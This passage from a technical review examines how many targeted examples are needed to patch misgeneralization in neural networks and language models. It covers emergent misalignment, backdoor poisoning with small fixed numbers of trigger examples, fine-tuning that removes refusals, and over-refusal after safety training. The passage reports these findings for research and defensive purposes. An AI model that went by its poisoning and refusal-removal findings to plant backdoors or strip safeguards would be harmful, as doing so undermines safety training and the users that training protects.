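The effect of each kind of example depends on how many of the other kind the data contains. For the equal-neighbours pattern, when the data contained ten or fewer intended-only examples, adding proxy-only examples did not reduce errors on intended-only cases, however many were added. The reverse also held. When intended-only examples made up about 1% of the data, adding proxy-only examples could even do harm. Jha and colleagues suggest that the models had by then found another shortcut, such as relying on particular pairs of numbers that happened to occur in training.

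This is awkward for developers because one kind of example is usually much easier to make. For example, a model may assume that one sentence implies another whenever they share most of their words. A simple template can produce any number of sentence pairs that share words without the implication, but a person probably has to write the pairs where one sentence implies the other without sharing words. Most patches of this sort therefore contain many proxy-only examples and few intended-only ones.

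Jha and colleagues kept the basic training set at 200,000 examples, so they could not tell whether the early shift depended on the number of counterexamples (about 2,000) or their share (about 1%). They also used a small network without pretraining and a single proxy feature, whereas real data usually contain several.

### Measuring how easily a model can read a feature

A sequence containing a 1 is obviously easier to recognise than one with equal neighbours, but other features are harder to compare. Jha and colleagues measured how easy a feature is to recognise, or its extractability, by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone the correct yes-or-no labels for a list of inputs they already have.

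A good prediction makes a label cheap to send. If a model gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.01 bits when it is 0.99, and nearly 7 bits when it is 0.01. To find the total, researchers train a classifier on the first block of labels and use its predictions to encode the next block. They then retrain it on everything sent so far and repeat until the list runs out:

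MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ *p*(label *i* | input *i*, classifier trained on earlier blocks).

A classifier learns an easily extractable feature from a few examples, so nearly all the later labels add very little loss and the total is small. If the feature is hard to extract, the classifier keeps making mistakes that add substantially to the total.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) repeated the number task and measured the same four patterns. The table gives both sets of measurements, each based on 200,000 examples. The sample sequences are shortened to five numbers.

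| Intended pattern | Sample sequence | MDL in Jha and colleagues (bits) | MDL in Lovering and colleagues (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 anywhere | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 | 290 |
| A repeated number at the start | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 | 176,000 |
| First number equals last | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 | 398,000 |
| Two equal neighbours anywhere | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 | 242,000 |

The order of the two hardest patterns differs between the columns. MDL values depend on the classifier and on which examples it has to tell apart, so they are only comparable within one set-up.

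Lovering and colleagues compared the two competing features by dividing the MDL of the proxy feature by the MDL of the intended one, so a ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier. For the pattern with a 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were proxy-only. For the pattern with equal first and last numbers, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network still failed when a large part of the training data was proxy-only.

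The researchers then had pretrained language models judge whether English sentences were grammatical. They made 20 training sets that each paired a grammatical rule with a proxy. In one, the rule concerned words like "ever", which normally need a negative context, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". The proxy was the presence of any negation word. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is a distinguishing example because it contains "not" but is ungrammatical.

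Lovering and colleagues started each training set with 2,000 sentences and added proxy-only sentences at rates from 0.1% to 50%. They recorded the lowest rate at which a model's F-score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) exceeded 0.99. This rate tended to be lower when the intended feature was easier relative to the proxy. The rank correlation between the MDL ratio and the required rate was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. In most cases the ratio predicted the rate better than either feature's MDL alone. For some pairs with an easier intended feature, the models followed the intended rule without any distinguishing examples.

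These correlations rest on 20 pairs of features, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that extractability causes the difference. The maze with extra dish grids partly addresses this, because the researchers changed the proxy's visibility and the failure rate changed with it. A bigger problem is that the English tests left out intended-only sentences, which are hard to write. Jha and colleagues' models could be perfect on every other kind of case and still fail on those. The recorded rates may therefore be enough to stop a model relying on the proxy where it misleads, but not enough to teach it the intended rule everywhere.

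### What pretraining changes

Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text, can reduce the number of distinguishing examples the model needs later. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained 12 versions of the RoBERTa language model on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. They compared these with the public version, RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

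They fine-tuned the models on 20 tasks in which a linguistic rule (such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing") and a surface rule (such as whether the sentence contains "the") gave the same answers. They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with distinguishing ones, and used sentences built from different templates to test which rule the model had adopted.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of distinguishing examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
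|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was never complete, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly switched at 0% |

The largest model's advantage was clearest on particular tasks, including one where the models could classify sentences by whether they contained an irregular past-tense verb or by whether they were in title case. The models with 100 million and 1 billion words of pretraining needed 1% distinguishing examples to generalise reliably by the verb. RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%, or 10 examples out of 10,000.

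To check whether the weaker models could recognise the linguistic features, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on tasks where only one rule fitted. Most models did nearly perfectly. The main exceptions were two features that models pretrained on less than 100 million words handled poorly. The comparison left out the combinations of model and feature that failed this test. Most models could therefore already detect the linguistic feature, and further pretraining mainly made them more likely to prefer it. But the model size was chosen separately for each amount of pretraining text, so size may explain some of the difference.

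The results also depended on the surface cue. Even without any distinguishing examples, the models seldom relied on sentence length, but they relied on title case much more than on the linguistic rules. A well-pretrained model may therefore need no patch for one surface cue and a large one for another.

The design of the data also helps explain why so few examples were enough. Warstadt and colleagues used two kinds of distinguishing sentences, some with only the linguistic feature and some with only the surface feature. Jha and colleagues' results suggest that the same number of examples, all of one kind, would work less well.

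### Why no single percentage transfers

A simple formula brings several of these findings together. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with two inputs. One input always points to the correct answer and has strength *b*. The other is a proxy that usually points to the correct answer and has strength *s*. If *p* is the share of examples on which the proxy points the wrong way, the condition for training to favour the proxy is

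*s*(1 − 2*p*) > *b*, or equivalently *p* < ½(1 − *b*/*s*).

If the proxy is no stronger than the intended feature, the condition never holds and no distinguishing examples are needed. If the proxy is 2% stronger, about 1% of the training examples must be distinguishing ones. That share rises to 10% when the proxy is 25% stronger and to 25% when it is twice as strong. In simulations, the model's behaviour changed about where the formula predicts. Real networks are not linear and nobody can measure *b* and *s* in them directly, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how much data a real network needs. But the formula shows how a modest difference in strength between two cues can multiply the data required.

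It also leaves out the order in which a network learns things. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small nonlinear network in which the intended rule is to answer according to whether two inputs differ. A third input usually predicts the answer, and the network learns to use it first, and very quickly. Once the network answers most examples confidently, those examples change its parameters very little, and the intended rule stays suppressed.

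They prove that if the share of distinguishing examples shrinks towards zero fast enough as the inputs get longer, accuracy on those examples also goes to zero. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut, and even though the number of distinguishing examples can grow without limit. In this idealised setting, at least, a large number of distinguishing examples can't make up for too small a share. Jha and colleagues had to leave that question open.

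When the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the intended rule. It also keeps the shortcut, and separate groups of units carry the two rules. Training on enough distinguishing examples to produce the right answers may therefore leave the shortcut in the network.

The optimizer, the procedure that uses the loss to update the parameters, can also change the result. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two optimizers on images of handwritten digits, with an added pixel as a misleading cue. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimizer, did better when the pixel was faint, and a newer one called Muon did better when it was bright. The number of distinguishing examples a model needs may therefore depend on the optimizer, even when the images are the same.

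The best available predictor of how much targeted data a model needs is how easily it can read the intended feature compared with the proxy. The next best are how heavily training penalizes each mistake, whether the examples include both kinds of counterexample, and how much relevant pretraining the model has had. A percentage from another project doesn't account for any of these factors. Jha and colleagues used the same network and the same proxy throughout, yet ten proxy-only examples were enough for one intended pattern and 100,000 were usually too few for another. Developers can get a better estimate by training their own model with several amounts of targeted data, each a few times larger than the last, and testing it on both kinds of distinguishing case and on ordinary cases. If accuracy rises on one kind of case while it falls on another, the model has probably moved to a new proxy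 rule, and the examples are still too few or too one-sided.

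## How many examples language models have needed, and at what cost

Developers usually patch a language model after most of its training is over, so experiments on these models are closer to real repairs than experiments on games and artificial tasks. Researchers have reported using anywhere from one example to several thousand. They used the fewest when restoring behaviour the model had shown shortly before. When the model had never behaved as intended, they used more and often removed only part of the failure.

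### Restoring behaviour the model recently had

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code. The model then gave malicious or illegal suggestions in reply to unrelated questions. To reverse this, they fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, about 140 examples, the share of misaligned answers to 44 test prompts had fallen to 0.1%, all from one ambiguous case. (The paper gives the total number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) After the same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the share was 0.5%.

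The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model that had received health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one that had received secure code, so the unrelated data had reduced the general malicious behaviour more than the habit of writing insecure code that led to it. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of misalignment, which also differs from an ordinary misgeneralization because deliberately bad training data caused it.

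Removing a backdoor has taken similar amounts of data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, then fine-tuning it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero.

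Restoring a model's refusals of harmful requests takes even less data, and so does removing them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples and found that the share of harmful requests they answered rose from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%. Ten safety examples reversed the damage, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example restored refusals to their earlier level, no matter how many harmful examples were used in fine-tuning.

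Guo and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring, at each layer, how strongly the model's internal state favoured refusing a harmful request or complying with it. After the harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up higher. By their measure, refusals had also become about 11 times as sensitive to small parameter changes in part of the final layer, while answers to science questions had become only 1.2 times as sensitive. On this account, the model still recognises a harmful request, and only the last step from recognition to refusal has broken. Adding a fixed refusal-style prefix, without any training, cut the success of harmful requests by 50%.

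If that is right, ten examples are enough because they reconnect two things the model has already learned. Patching a failure the model has always had may require teaching it the distinction itself, and these small numbers are a poor guide to how much data that takes.

### Reducing failures the model already had

The broadest evidence on such patches comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' questions.

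The median training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to about 2,800 for hallucination. The median was about 900 for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and between 430 and 470 for sycophancy, deception and power seeking. These figures cover all the agents' attempts, good and bad, so they show typical set sizes, not the minimum needed. For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved on the original model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the improvements were often partial. The best method for sycophancy closed 26.4% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

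For any given failure, the better methods generally hadn't used more data. The rank correlation of training set size with score was between −0.12 and 0.11 for seven of the ten failures. Power seeking was the one clear exception, where the lowest-scoring tenth of methods averaged 286 examples and the highest-scoring tenth averaged 530. Chen and colleagues point out that the methods also differed in many other ways, so adding examples to a fixed method might still help.

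One of those other differences was the training objective, or loss. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with restrictions. When the agents could use only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given answer, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could construct any data they liked. This rose to 18.7% when they could also use a loss based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss compares the model's predictions with those of a frozen copy of the model. Each condition was a single run on a single failure, but the difference is large.

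Another experiment found that the choice of loss function can change the number of examples needed about tenfold. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that uses a small set of safety examples to keep a model safe while it learns a new task. With ten examples, the model's harmfulness score was 4.6 under a KL loss and 31.5 under the ordinary supervised loss, which needed at least 100 examples to do comparably well. A likely reason is that a supervised example specifies only the next word, whereas a KL loss provides a target probability for every possible word.

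Chen and colleagues also tried a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create the training data. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. The trained model scored 65% on Petri, an automated audit in which an AI holds test conversations with a model and grades its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. For comparison, the published training recipe for the open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

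This comparison somewhat overstates how well the smaller amount of training data works. The early version had already trained on some alignment data, and the researchers chose the best-performing version using the same audit that produced the 65% figure. They also measured only ten failures, while a full alignment process has to address many more.

Collecting every failure may not be necessary either. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested patches made from successful jailbreaks on two models, OLMoE and Qwen. In most settings, patches made from a quarter to a half of the collected jailbreaks worked about as well as patches made from all of them, although results fluctuated more for stronger attacks such as persuasion.

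A few hundred examples was already the usual number needed in 2023, when many open models had no safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 examples of safe responses to harmful instructions. The first 100 safety examples began to reduce harmful answers, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. A model whose safety examples were phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied more often with harmful instructions than one trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

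The table compares four of these repairs.

| Source and model | Targeted examples | Ordinary examples in the same run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | About 140 | None | 0.1% misaligned answers on 44 prompts |
| *Poisoning Attacks*, GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 100 | None | Backdoor works less than 30% of the time |
| Chen and colleagues, early Claude Opus 4.8 | About 2,400 in all | Any are part of the 2,400 | 65% on an audit of ten failures |
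| Bianchi and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) | 20,000 | Far fewer harmful answers on several test sets |

### Whether the count or the share matters

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of the number of targeted examples from the effect of their share of the training data. Bianchi and colleagues kept the ordinary data at 20,000 examples, so adding targeted examples raised both their number and their share. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the targeted examples the same and vary the amount of ordinary data.

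The poisoning researchers tested fine-tuning as well as pretraining. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and the amount of ordinary data made little difference. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. Those examples were 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

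They also searched for a simple formula that fitted the Llama results. If *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples, it gives

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*).

As *β* grows, 0.86^*β* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches its ceiling of 0.86. According to the formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the dataset.

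Even with a fixed dataset, the number of examples needed depended on how the model was trained. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate setting and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. Pythia needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch (the group of examples behind one parameter update) contained more of them. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on the new behaviour to learn it. If so, a hundred targeted examples will have more effect when spread over many batches than when packed into two or three.

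In an experiment on refusals, however, adding ordinary data weakened the patch even though the number of targeted examples stayed the same. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 394 refusal examples mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation. The model still failed on 24% of test requests when the refusal examples made up 2% of the mixture (with about 19,300 ordinary conversations), but on none when they made up 5% (with about 7,500). Wrong refusals rose from 3% before the patch to 6% with the 2% mixture and 22% with the 5% mixture.

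The two results are compatible if what matters is whether the ordinary data train the model against the new behaviour. The backdoor's trigger was a string of three Latin words that ordinary text never contains, so ordinary examples gave the model no reason to change its response to it. The poisoned datasets also included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example, which showed exactly when the new behaviour applied. A refusal patch has no such marker, because harmful and harmless requests share most of their vocabulary. Every ordinary conversation also trains the model to answer.

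Most patches for misgeneralization probably resemble the refusal case, because the proxy rule gives the right answer on ordinary data and each ordinary example reinforces it. The same was true in the maze games and in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, where any number of distinguishing examples could fail if they made up too small a share of the training data. The number of distinguishing examples alone is a safer guide when the failing inputs have an obvious mark that ordinary inputs lack.

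In Guo and colleagues' repairs, undoing the effects of fifty times as much harmless fine-tuning took five times as many safety examples, so the number of examples needed grew, but more slowly than the amount of fine-tuning data. Before a developer uses a successful patch in a larger training run, it is worth repeating the small version with the same targeted examples and several times as much ordinary data. If the failure returns, the patch needs more targeted examples as the run grows.

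### Wrong refusals

A model can stop giving harmful answers by refusing more requests of every kind. Bianchi and colleagues tested for this with 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" LLaMA 7B, trained with 2,000 safety examples in its data, responded with unwarranted caution to more than half. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests of this kind. If so, the rule "refuse anything that mentions shooting or killing" would fit the safety examples as well as the intended rule, and the patch would have replaced one proxy rule with another.

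Standard tests of ability didn't reveal the problem. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000, the largest number tested.

Refusals of harmless requests also limited what Chen and colleagues' agents could achieve. In a week-long search, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful or dishonest behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. An automatic check rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed this check.

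The highest-scoring method in that search closed 64.5% of the gap for sycophancy and 43.2% for helping users cause harm, but it was rejected. The best method that passed every check closed only 16.7% and 9.4%. The rejected method raised the rating for excessive refusal from the original model's 1.01 to 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10. Some developers might accept that increase for so large an improvement. How effective a patch looks therefore depends on how many wrong refusals its developers will tolerate, and they should set that limit before comparing amounts of training data.

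A more direct remedy is to add harmless requests that look like the harmful ones, each with a helpful answer. These are the second kind of counterexample that Jha and colleagues found their models needed. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed, 55% used training data with matched pairs, such as the same scenario with and without pressure from the user. Harmless lookalikes have an advantage over more general conversation because they teach the model where to stop refusing, while general conversation mostly strengthens its tendency to answer, even when the request is harmful.

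### Forgetting and the mix with ordinary data

Fine-tuning changes parameters that a model also uses for other tasks, so the model can lose abilities it had before, which is called forgetting. In *Safety at One Shot*, safety examples beyond the first few added little safety, while performance on the model's main task dropped noticeably. In a second week-long search by Chen and colleagues' agents, on the larger Qwen2.5-72B, 24 of the 90 rejected methods made the model significantly worse at grade-school arithmetic.

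The usual protection is to train on ordinary data alongside the targeted examples. Bianchi and colleagues' 20,000 general instructions served this purpose. The agents' methods included some such safeguard 63% of the time, either by replaying ordinary examples or by penalising the model for drifting away from its original predictions. In the second version, training minimises

loss on the targeted examples + *λ* × divergence from the original model on ordinary inputs,

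where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *λ* is zero, nothing holds the model's other behaviour in place. If it is very large, the model can hardly change at all. The choice of inputs matters too, because the original model is the one with the failure. If the "ordinary" inputs include cases from the failure region, the penalty will protect the mistake along with everything else.

Ordinary training data preserve only the abilities they give the model practice in. When the poisoning researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, its accuracy on an easy multiple-choice science test fell from 95% to 50%. The examples included no multiple-choice questions, and part of the drop came from the model explaining its answer instead of giving a letter. A version trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, scored 75%, possibly because its data were more varied.

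Refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 6% in the original model to 29% without poisoned examples and 39% with them. These figures come from 100 questions per test and one model of each kind, so the differences between the two fine-tuned models are uncertain. The fall from 95% is too large to be due to chance. It also means that developers may be wrong to blame all forgetting on the targeted examples, and that a control run on the ordinary data alone is worthwhile.

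More ordinary data can also dilute the patch, as the refusal experiment found, so developers have to adjust the amounts of ordinary and targeted data together. They learn more by increasing the ordinary data until abilities recover and wrong refusals fall, then adding targeted examples if the failure comes back, than by searching for a single best percentage.

### Patching late or adding the data earlier

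A late patch takes little compute because developers can repeat it without retraining the whole model. It can also be more effective per example than mixing good data into the original training set. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of secure and insecure code, always 6,000 examples in total. The model still became mildly misaligned when 1,500 of those examples were secure, yet about 140 good examples were enough to remove misalignment later. The comparison isn't quite even, since the insecure examples in the mixture kept pushing the model toward misalignment during training. Still, it suggests removing bad data before adding a patch.

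Developers can also add targeted data during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. In the test, each model chose between a good and a bad action in short scenarios. Before any later training, the documents reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%. On scenarios from sources the documents hadn't covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

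Tice and colleagues then compared different times for adding the documents. One model saw about 5.5 billion tokens of them spread over its whole training. Another saw 500 million tokens, all in the last 1% of training, where they made up half of the data. After identical fine-tuning as chat assistants, the first model chose the bad action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. Adding the documents late was therefore nearly as effective, with about a tenth of the data. It also reduced ability less. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to 47% when the documents came at the end, compared with 45% when they ran throughout training. They had the budget for only one training run of each kind, so a gap of two points may be chance.

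Even the late dose of 500 million tokens, or nearly 700,000 documents of average length, is far larger than a fine-tuning patch. Pretraining on that much data may still be worthwhile if the effects last longer, since 100 harmless examples were enough to undo refusals in Guo and colleagues' models.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, adding safety data, such as refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text, from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. They trained another model only on text without harmful content. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way, first as assistants and then on maths problems. With ordinary text generation, the model given safety data from 20% onwards best resisted harmful requests after the maths training. Models given safety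 data from 0% or 20% also refused slightly fewer harmless requests than those given it later.

Models that got safety data earlier also got more of it in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. But the model that had safety data from the beginning, and therefore had the most, was not the most robust, so amount can't be the whole explanation.

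The timing of examples within a single fine-tuning run also matters. The poisoning researchers placed theirs at the beginning, at the end or evenly throughout, and even spacing worked best. Examples at the beginning lost most of their effect as ordinary training continued. Examples at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them, but had little effect when the learning rate declined towards zero over the run, as it does in many training schedules. A developer who adds a patch to the end of such a run may wrongly conclude that it had too few examples. If a model will be trained further after its patch, mixing some of the targeted examples into that training is probably safer than relying on the patch to last.

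## Weighting or repeating the examples already at hand

Finding and labelling new distinguishing examples takes work, so developers who have only a few often try to increase their effect on training. They can show each example more often (oversampling) or multiply its loss by a factor (importance weighting). Both methods raise the examples' share of the average loss, and a small share limited the repair in the maze games and the refusal experiment. But neither method adds information about the failure region, and the weights can end up having almost no effect on a network that trains until it fits every example.

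### Oversampling with and without a correction

Importance weights come from statistics, where they let a researcher estimate an average over one distribution, p, from samples of another, q. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the average gives

E_p[f] = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x) = E_q[f · p/q].

Here E_p[f] is the average of f when cases come from p, and the ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of case x. The identity holds only if q gives some probability to every case that contributes to the average under p, because weighting can't make up for a case that q never produces.

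When f is the training loss, developers can oversample with or without these weights, and the results differ greatly. Suppose a training set has 100,000 cases, of which 100 are distinguishing, and the developers oversample those 100 so that they make up 10% of the cases the model sees instead of 0.1%.

The correcting weights count each distinguishing case as 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 and each ordinary case as 0.999/0.9 ≈ 1.11. The expected loss is then the same as before, so the proxy rule scores as well as it did on the original data. Only the noise changes. In the original data, about nine in ten batches of 100 contain no distinguishing case, whereas the new batches contain about ten each. If all the distinguishing cases had the same loss, the variance of their contribution would fall about 111-fold, while the contribution of ordinary cases would become somewhat noisier. This does nothing to patch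 the model, but it is a good way to measure how often a model fails in normal use, because testers can concentrate on rare cases and still recover the true overall rate.

A patch requires the developers to leave out the correcting weights, which changes the objective. A model that gets every distinguishing case wrong then loses 10% of the available score instead of 0.1%.

Developers can also reach the new objective by weighting the examples instead of changing how often they appear. With the 10% mix as the target p and the existing data as q, each distinguishing case gets a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100 and each ordinary case gets 0.9/0.999 ≈ 0.9. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that weighting and repeating are equivalent if every update uses the whole dataset, but not if updates use small batches. With weighting, most batches in this example contain no distinguishing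 case, and the occasional one that appears counts a hundred times. Repetition spreads the same emphasis evenly across batches. For languages with little training data, the researchers found that repetition led to faster learning but a higher risk of overfitting, which means fitting the training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. They therefore recommend heavy repetition at the start of training and less later.

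### What a hundred copies add

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few cases dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, the weights add up to 100 × 100 + 99,900 × 0.9009 ≈ 100,000. Their squares add up to 100 × 10,000 + 99,900 × 0.8116 ≈ 1,081,000. The effective sample size is therefore 100,000²/1,081,000, or about 9,250. The table shows the same calculation for other shares.

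| Share given to distinguishing cases | Weight of each distinguishing case | Weight of each ordinary case | Effective sample size | Distinct distinguishing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (unchanged) | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 92,500 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.90 | 9,250 | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.50 | 400 | 100 |

Even 9,250 is too optimistic for a patch. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being estimated, which *balance* (2023), a description of a software package for survey data, calls "haphazard weights". *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that this approximation can introduce a substantial error. A patch badly violates the assumption because its heavy weights fall on exactly the cases where the model fails.

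Suppose testers use a fresh sample of the same make-up, and the model fails on 30% of the distinguishing cases and on no others. Its failure rate in the 10% mix is then 3%. If all 9,250 cases were equally weighted, the standard error of that rate would be about 0.18 percentage points. The actual standard error is about 0.46 points, because all the uncertainty comes from the 100 distinguishing cases.

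Repeating a training example gives it more weight but adds no evidence about the rest of the failure region. A hundred copies of a maze all have the cheese in the same square, so any rule that fits the original also fits the copies. Evidence about the rest of the region has to come from new variants. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that a larger and more diverse set of correction data further reduced reliance on misleading cues.

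### Why weights can fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weighting examples may not last. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 epochs (complete passes through the training data), the share of images labelled as dogs no longer had any clear relation to the weights.

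They also compared the networks' predictions image by image. For each of 17 weightings, they took a majority vote over nine random starts, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the vote removes some random variation, but the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random start.

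The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier. An example's margin, *m*, measures how far the classifier's score for it lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large margins, the standard classification loss is about e^(−*m*). Multiplying it by a weight *w* gives

*w* · e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *w*)).

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by ln 100, or about 4.6. Once the classifier gets every training example right, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the parameters, which multiplies all the margins by the same factor. A shift of 4.6 is large when margins are around 5, but it becomes negligible as they grow to around 500.

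With enough training, the boundary approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, known as the max-margin boundary. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple argument for why weights can't move this boundary. Giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as making that many copies of it. The copies sit at the same point as the original, so the nearest examples and the boundary stay where they were. The argument applies equally to oversampling. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops the theory formally and extends it to nonlinear networks under some further conditions.

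The max-margin account explains why weights lose their effect, but not why the network ends up with the proxy rule. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) address that question in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only about 1% of the images show blond men, so "men aren't blond" is a workable proxy rule. They weighted each group (such as blond men) in inverse proportion to its size, then made the network larger.

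The smallest network couldn't fit all the training data, and its error on new images from its worst group was 25.6%. The largest networks fitted every training image but misclassified more than 60% of new images from the worst group, even though their average error was lower. They had classified the blond men in the training set correctly without learning anything that helped with other blond men.

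Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that a network with more capacity than it needs tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In the earlier example, a model that follows the proxy rule has to memorise the 100 distinguishing cases. If the intended feature is hard to detect in 5% of all cases, a model that follows the intended rule has to memorise about 5,000 cases. Copying each distinguishing case a hundred times doesn't change this comparison, because a model that memorises a case also gets all its copies right.

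They prove a version of this for a linear model with many extra noise inputs, which the model can use to memorise examples. When the proxy agrees with the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and is much less noisy than the intended feature, the model misclassifies at least two thirds of the examples in some group. In their simulations, larger models no longer did worse on the worst-performing group once the groups were equal in size.

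### Ways to keep the rare examples influential

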